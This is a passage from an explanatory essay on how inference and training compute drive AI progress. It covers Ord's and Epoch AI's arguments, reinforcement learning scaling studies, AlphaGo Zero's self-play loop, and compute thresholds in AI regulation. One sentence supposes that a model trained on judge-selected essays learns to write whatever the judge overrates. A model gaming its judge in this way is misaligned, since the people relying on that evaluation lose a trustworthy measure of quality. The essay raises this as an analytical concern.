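where T is the answer's length in tokens and L is now only the avoidable part of the loss. Suppose one model has an avoidable loss of 0.0002 per token and another 0.0001. On a 100-token answer, they succeed 98% and 99% of the time. On a 10,000-token solution, they succeed 14% and 37% of the time. The formula assumes that every error is fatal, so it exaggerates the effect for reasoning models, which can notice and correct their mistakes.

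Fogelson and colleagues also prove that whether the lead disappears can depend on the choice of measure. If a score has a maximum, the gap between two developers whose compute grows at different exponential rates must eventually shrink to zero. If it has no maximum, the gap closes only when the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This double logarithm grows extremely slowly, rising as much between 10¹² and 10²⁴ operations as between 10²⁴ and 10⁴⁸.

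An AIME score can't exceed 100%, so small models were bound to catch up eventually, though this doesn't tell us when. The length of task that a model can complete has no such limit. If a task has n steps and each fails with a small probability ε, a model completes the task half the time when n is about 0.69/ε. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% improves single-step accuracy by half a percentage point, but doubles that length from about 69 steps to 139. By the Chinchilla law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times the training compute.

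## What the answer changes in forecasts of progress

A laboratory with spare inference compute can use it to give each user's answer more computation or to produce training data for its next model. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, drew this distinction in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) and argued that the two uses lead to different futures. Extra compute for one answer improves only that answer, and the next answer needs just as much, whereas better training data improves every answer the next model gives, including those used to train the model after it.

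VibeThinker-3B's AIME score comes mostly from training compute, so Ord's case of internal use fits it better than the case of serving users, although the latter is easier to quantify.

### What a hundredfold increase in inference is worth

Suppose a laboratory lets its model use 100 times as much compute on every answer. If 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference replace one of training, as in MIRI's data on reasoning models, the answers improve as much as they would with

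$$10^{2/1.4}\approx 27$$

times the training compute. Ord's rule of thumb, which counts each order of magnitude of inference as 0.7 of pretraining, gives nearly the same result.

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% range of four to six. At that rate, a 27-fold increase takes about two years. But laboratories also improve their algorithms, which Ho and colleagues estimated reduces the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of six each year. If so, effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, and the extra inference is worth only about one year of progress.

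The laboratory gets this gain once. A year later, its model is still two years ahead of where training compute alone would have put it. To add another year to that lead every year, the laboratory would have to multiply the compute per answer by 5^1.4, or about 9.5, each year. After three years, each answer would use more than 860 times the original compute.

Current methods usually stop improving answers after a few orders of magnitude more compute, so the laboratory would probably run out of useful ways to use the compute first. That limit can rise, however. OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on a set of reasoning puzzles. MIRI found that newer models generally keep improving for longer as they write more tokens, but with no consistent trend in how much they gain from each extra token. Further gains may therefore come in steps, when researchers find ways to make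 longer answers useful.

Longer answers also delay a new model's effect on the economy. Chips that can run a million copies of a model can run only 10,000 copies that each use 100 times the compute. The first AI system to match people at some job might cost more than their wages, which would give researchers and governments time to study it before it spread.

For a handful of important problems, however, cost is hardly an obstacle. Ord gives the example of a developer that trains a model on 10 trillion tokens and uses it for a single question. The answer could run to trillions of tokens before it noticeably affected the total compute budget. Forecasts should therefore separate what the best system can do once, at great expense, from what millions of people can use every day.

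### How quickly the price falls

In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI argued that high inference costs don't last, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. Costs fall because smaller models come to match older large ones, models need fewer tokens for the same problem, and chips improve. In Epoch AI's example, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI system first manages it would, at the tenfold rate, cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

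Other estimates range much more widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found a five- to tenfold fall each year, using the cost of running whole benchmarks. Epoch AI had earlier measured the price per token at which models reached fixed scores on six benchmarks, and MIRI calculated the cost of running the Artificial Analysis index.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Time for a hundredfold extra cost to disappear |
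|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress*, whole benchmarks | 5 to 10 times | 2 to 2.9 years |
| Epoch AI, price per token | 9 to 900 times | 8 months to 2.1 years |
| MIRI, median for the Artificial Analysis index | 73 times | 13 months |

The slower estimates are more believable for hard problems. Price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model writes, and reasoning models write a lot of them. Epoch AI now considers its token-price data a poor guide to reasoning models and unusually vulnerable to contamination. MIRI's result depends heavily on the method. A weighted average gave a 32,000-fold annual fall, mainly because o1 had been so expensive, and dropping the capability level that o1 distorted reduced this to 27-fold. The threefold fall on FrontierMath over eight months equals about fivefold a year.

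The price of a fixed capability falls partly because training improves, so setting these price falls against the 9.5-fold yearly increase in compute per answer would count some of the progress twice. The comparison doesn't show that a laboratory could keep adding inference at no extra cost. Small models account for a large part of the fall in prices, and Epoch AI warns that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle in use. The price of dependable work may therefore be falling more slowly than the price of a benchmark score.

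### A loop of search and training

The internal use of inference could have a much larger effect. A model searches for better solutions than it can find in one attempt, a new model learns to produce them directly, and the search starts again from the better model. Ord's main example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play Go without any human games:

1. A neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who will win. At the start, its estimates are random.
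2. A tree search consults the network thousands of times and finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The program plays 25,000 games against itself in this way.
3. Training adjusts the network to choose the search's moves without searching, and to predict the winners of those games.
4. The program plays the next 25,000 games with the improved network.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. Its progress stopped after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds, when the network could no longer get much better at predicting what the search would choose.

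Elo points measure the strength of Go players, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. The final network was rated 3,055 without any search, roughly the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with search. Search still added over 2,000 points even though the network had already learned much of the search's skill in training. This fits the view that training and inference are complements.

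Mathematics shares Go's most important advantage, which is that results can be checked exactly and with little compute. The rules of Go determine who won, and an answer key or a proof checker such as Lean determines whether a solution counts. But a Go program can train against an opponent as strong as itself, so its games get harder as it improves. In mathematics, someone has to write new problems. rStar-Math's developers stopped after four rounds, when they found that most of the unsolved problems they checked had wrong answer keys. A proof checker helps because a model can try to prove a statement whose answer nobody knows, but the checker can't determine whether the statement is worth proving.

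Most other fields lack the reliable check on answers that competition mathematics has. Ord suggests that an AI laboratory could generate many essays, edit them repeatedly and keep the most original and accurate. But a model would have to do most of the judging, and the next model, trained on the selected essays, would learn to write whatever the judge overrates. Experiments in biology or engineering are a more reliable check, but they can take months.

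Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a revised version of the earlier essay, raises the possibility that the loop will work in mathematics and programming but not elsewhere. AI systems would then become superhuman in several fields but not in general. Ord also cited the lack of any known success with language models as a reason for doubt. MIRI found that conditions have become more favorable because generating training data is getting much cheaper, but public data can't show whether a laboratory is running such a loop.

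Progress in mathematics may not carry over to other fields, because a loop that works in mathematics could leave a model's other abilities unchanged or even damage them. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. On a puzzle called BoxNet, the Qwen model's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while the Gemma model's fell.

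### How reinforcement learning scales

Reinforcement learning is the widely used method most similar to this loop. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), it reduces the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

By a rough calculation, a model gets far less information from reinforcement learning than from pretraining on the same number of tokens. At a pretraining loss of 1.97 nats per token, each token carries about 2.8 bits that the model didn't predict, so 10,000 tokens carry about 28,000 bits. A right-or-wrong reward for a 10,000-token solution carries at most one bit, and the average is about 0.01 bits if the model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts. This helps explain why distillation did better than reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's comparison, since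 a student model can learn from every token of its teacher's solution.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord used the charts that OpenAI published with o1 to estimate the returns on inference and reinforcement learning compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times the compute. Ord then assumed that a thousandfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, which is the usual step between whole-numbered GPT models. Matching that step through reinforcement learning would therefore take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

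Early reinforcement learning improved models with little extra compute because it started from almost nothing. If it grows from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, total training compute rises by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. On Ord's figures, that increase would improve the model only as much as 2.2 times the pretraining would. Ord concluded in October 2025 that the leading laboratories were near the point where the two are equal, and that gains from little extra compute might end after one more tenfold increase.

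Epoch AI objected that the charts have few data points and no numbers on their horizontal axes, and that better algorithms can change the slope. One newer method gains more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as the standard GRPO method, though at much smaller scales than o1's. Doubling the slope would halve the orders of magnitude needed, reducing Ord's factor of a million to a thousand. Because the estimate depends so much on the choice of algorithm, it isn't enough to support a forecast by itself.

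The faster method is ScaleRL, from the largest public study of the question. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. They fitted this curve:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R is the share of problems solved after training with compute C. R₀ is the starting score, A is the score's ceiling, and C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain. B controls how steeply the score rises. With B = 2, about the value for ScaleRL, training with twice C_mid gives 80% of the possible gain, four times gives 94%, and ten times gives 99%. After that, more reinforcement learning of the same kind adds almost nothing to the score.

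Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. The ceiling was about 61% on new problems from the same collection, but it wasn't fixed. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised an earlier recipe's ceiling from 52% to 61%, and longer solutions also raised the ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model beat the 8-billion-parameter model's score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* therefore treats these curves as a way to get the most out of a given base model.

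Two companies have since reported steady gains over long reinforcement learning runs. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows scores rising in a straight line against the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute, with improvement on tasks not used in training. The share of training problems solved at least once in 16 attempts also rose, so the model wasn't just becoming more reliable on problems it could already solve easily. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a similar long, log-linear improvement in a model with a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active. These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning had already stopped working, but they are compatible with Ord's worry about how much compute further gains require. On a log-linear trend, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so if a tenfold increase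 adds 5 points, a hundredfold increase adds 10.

The straight line and the curve with a ceiling are hard to tell apart over a short range. Cheng and colleagues fitted both to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Predictions were reliable in mathematics but much less so in coding and planning. This experiment does not justify extending either curve by a factor of a thousand.

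Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) had more success with long-range predictions in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, but for agents playing two video games. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, enough for the stronger agent to win nearly 80% of comparisons with the weaker one. The trend held for compute increases of up to a hundredfold. Yet in Craftax the best model size didn't always grow with compute, and Zheng and colleagues argue that no scaling law will hold for every environment. A forecaster therefore can't apply a curve from mathematics to, say, scientific research.

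The best evidence on how pretraining affects these curves comes from chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They summarized the results in one formula:

$$R=f(L_{\text{pre}})+g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

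L_pre is the loss after pretraining, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of compute. f gives the score at C_ref, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher, and models trained on more text improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

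As total compute grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. Starting reinforcement learning too early gave poor results. So a laboratory with more compute should give reinforcement learning a larger share while still increasing pretraining. This is good evidence that the two complement each other, though the models were tiny by current standards.

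### What the four views predict

The four explanations of the small models' scores imply different forecasts:

| View | Pace of the frontier | Spread to cheap hardware | Demand for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and self-generated data replace size | Continues even if the largest training runs stop growing | Fast, and needs no new large models | Moves from pretraining to search and data generation |
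| Reasoning is compact, knowledge is not | Fast in mathematics, but broad knowledge still needs larger models | Fast for reasoning, slow for obscure facts | Large models remain necessary for general use |
| Small models depend on large ones | Follows the largest training runs | Follows the frontier after a delay, then stalls if the frontier stalls | Large training runs continue, and many small models share their cost |
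| Training and inference are complements | Fastest when both grow | Easy tasks spread quickly, hard ones stay expensive | Grows for both training and inference |

Growth in training compute may soon slow, which would help to test these predictions. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year and will reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs would not make economic sense. If runs stopped lengthening, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year unless laboratories added chips faster.

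Chip supply may also become a limit. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, half the growth rate of frontier training compute. Anthropic and OpenAI can currently expand their compute faster than world supply grows because much of the world's AI compute belongs to others. Epoch AI expects they may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total production.

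If growth in training compute slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the hundredfold increase in inference compute from the earlier example would be worth 3.6 years of training growth instead of two. Inference would then look more important in forecasts even though its benefit hadn't changed. If small models kept improving at their present pace for several years after the largest training runs stopped growing, this would support the view that self-generated data replaces size. A stall within about a year, roughly the time small models now take to catch up with the frontier, would instead suggest that they depend on large models.

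Small models that use less compute per answer wouldn't necessarily reduce the demand for chips. If an answer takes a tenth of the compute but people ask for twenty times as many answers, total inference compute doubles. The chips could be more spread out, though, because a large training run benefits from having its chips in one place, while many smaller data centers can serve answers to users. A shift from training to inference would therefore ease the need for so much electricity at a single site.

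Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how five leading developers divide their compute between research, training and inference. A steady shift toward inference would fit several of the views, so these estimates will be most useful alongside evidence on whether small models still need new teacher models.

### Forecasters who have changed their minds

In February 2025, Ord warned that a loop of search and training could bring artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, sooner. That October, after estimating the returns to reinforcement learning, he wrote that progress from compute would be slower than expected and that this "lengthens timelines", though he didn't say by how many years. He also assumed in the later forecast that the growth of pretraining had stalled.

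Epoch AI gave no new date in its reply either. It treated the high cost of inference as temporary and the evidence on reinforcement learning as thin, and it gave higher priority to research on how quickly cheaper models catch up.

According to Globaia, the evaluation group METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3, and its estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI systems that help researchers.

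If METR is right, a forecast based only on training compute would have missed the speedup. But we can learn little about small models from the estimate, because an AI system that helps with research may be very large. The feedback loop also differs from AlphaGo Zero's, which ran without human help between rounds, because people still choose the experiments and use AI to carry them out faster.

### Rules that count training compute

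Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU AI Act's threshold is 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶, as did a US executive order, since withdrawn. Ord worried that inference compute could undermine such rules, because a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might use 10,000 times more inference compute and perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷.

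The risk is greatest when someone needs only a few answers, such as help with a chemical weapon, because they may be able to afford an answer even if it costs 10,000 times as much. Ord wrote in his first essay of "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds, but in his revised report he was more cautious and wrote only that inference complicates it, since the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training compute and also benefit from longer answers.

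MIRI's Technical Governance Team has proposed an international agreement with much lower limits, which would halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and post-training runs above 10²³. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and oversight. In Ruiloba Portilla's analysis, returns to longer answers level off, and models with more training compute score higher at every token budget. This supports the claim that such limits would still constrain capability, because inference compute can't raise a model's capability indefinitely.

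Better algorithms may weaken a fixed limit on training compute more than longer answers do, because their effect accumulates. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, models trained just under the limit gain the equivalent of a tenfold increase in compute about every 15 months. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability steady. Meta reports that its new pretraining methods match the capability of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute.

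Self-generated data is the harder problem for MIRI's proposal, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges. Some estimates from earlier sections show what the limits would allow:

| Training run | Operations (estimate) | Under MIRI's proposed limits |
|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-1.5B, post-training | 6 × 10²¹ | Allowed |
| A 3-billion-parameter base model, 18 trillion tokens | 3.2 × 10²³ | Allowed with approval |
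| DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero, post-training | 2 × 10²³ | Prohibited if counted as one run |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, pretraining | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Under limits on training compute, a developer could still train a small model but not a new large teacher like R1, though teachers that people have already downloaded would remain available. If small models depend on large ones, the limits would keep them from improving much beyond what existing teachers can offer. But if small models can keep improving on their own data, they could become more capable without any training run that exceeds the limits.

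Whether a compute limit applies would also depend on how regulators count repeated rounds. Ten post-training runs of 5 × 10²² operations each stay below the limit of 10²³, but together they use five times the limit. A rule meant to stop a self-improvement loop would have to add up the compute from every round, including the compute used to generate the data. Ord says that the EU AI Act counts inference used during training, but its oversight begins only when a company places the model on the EU market, so a laboratory could run many rounds before then.
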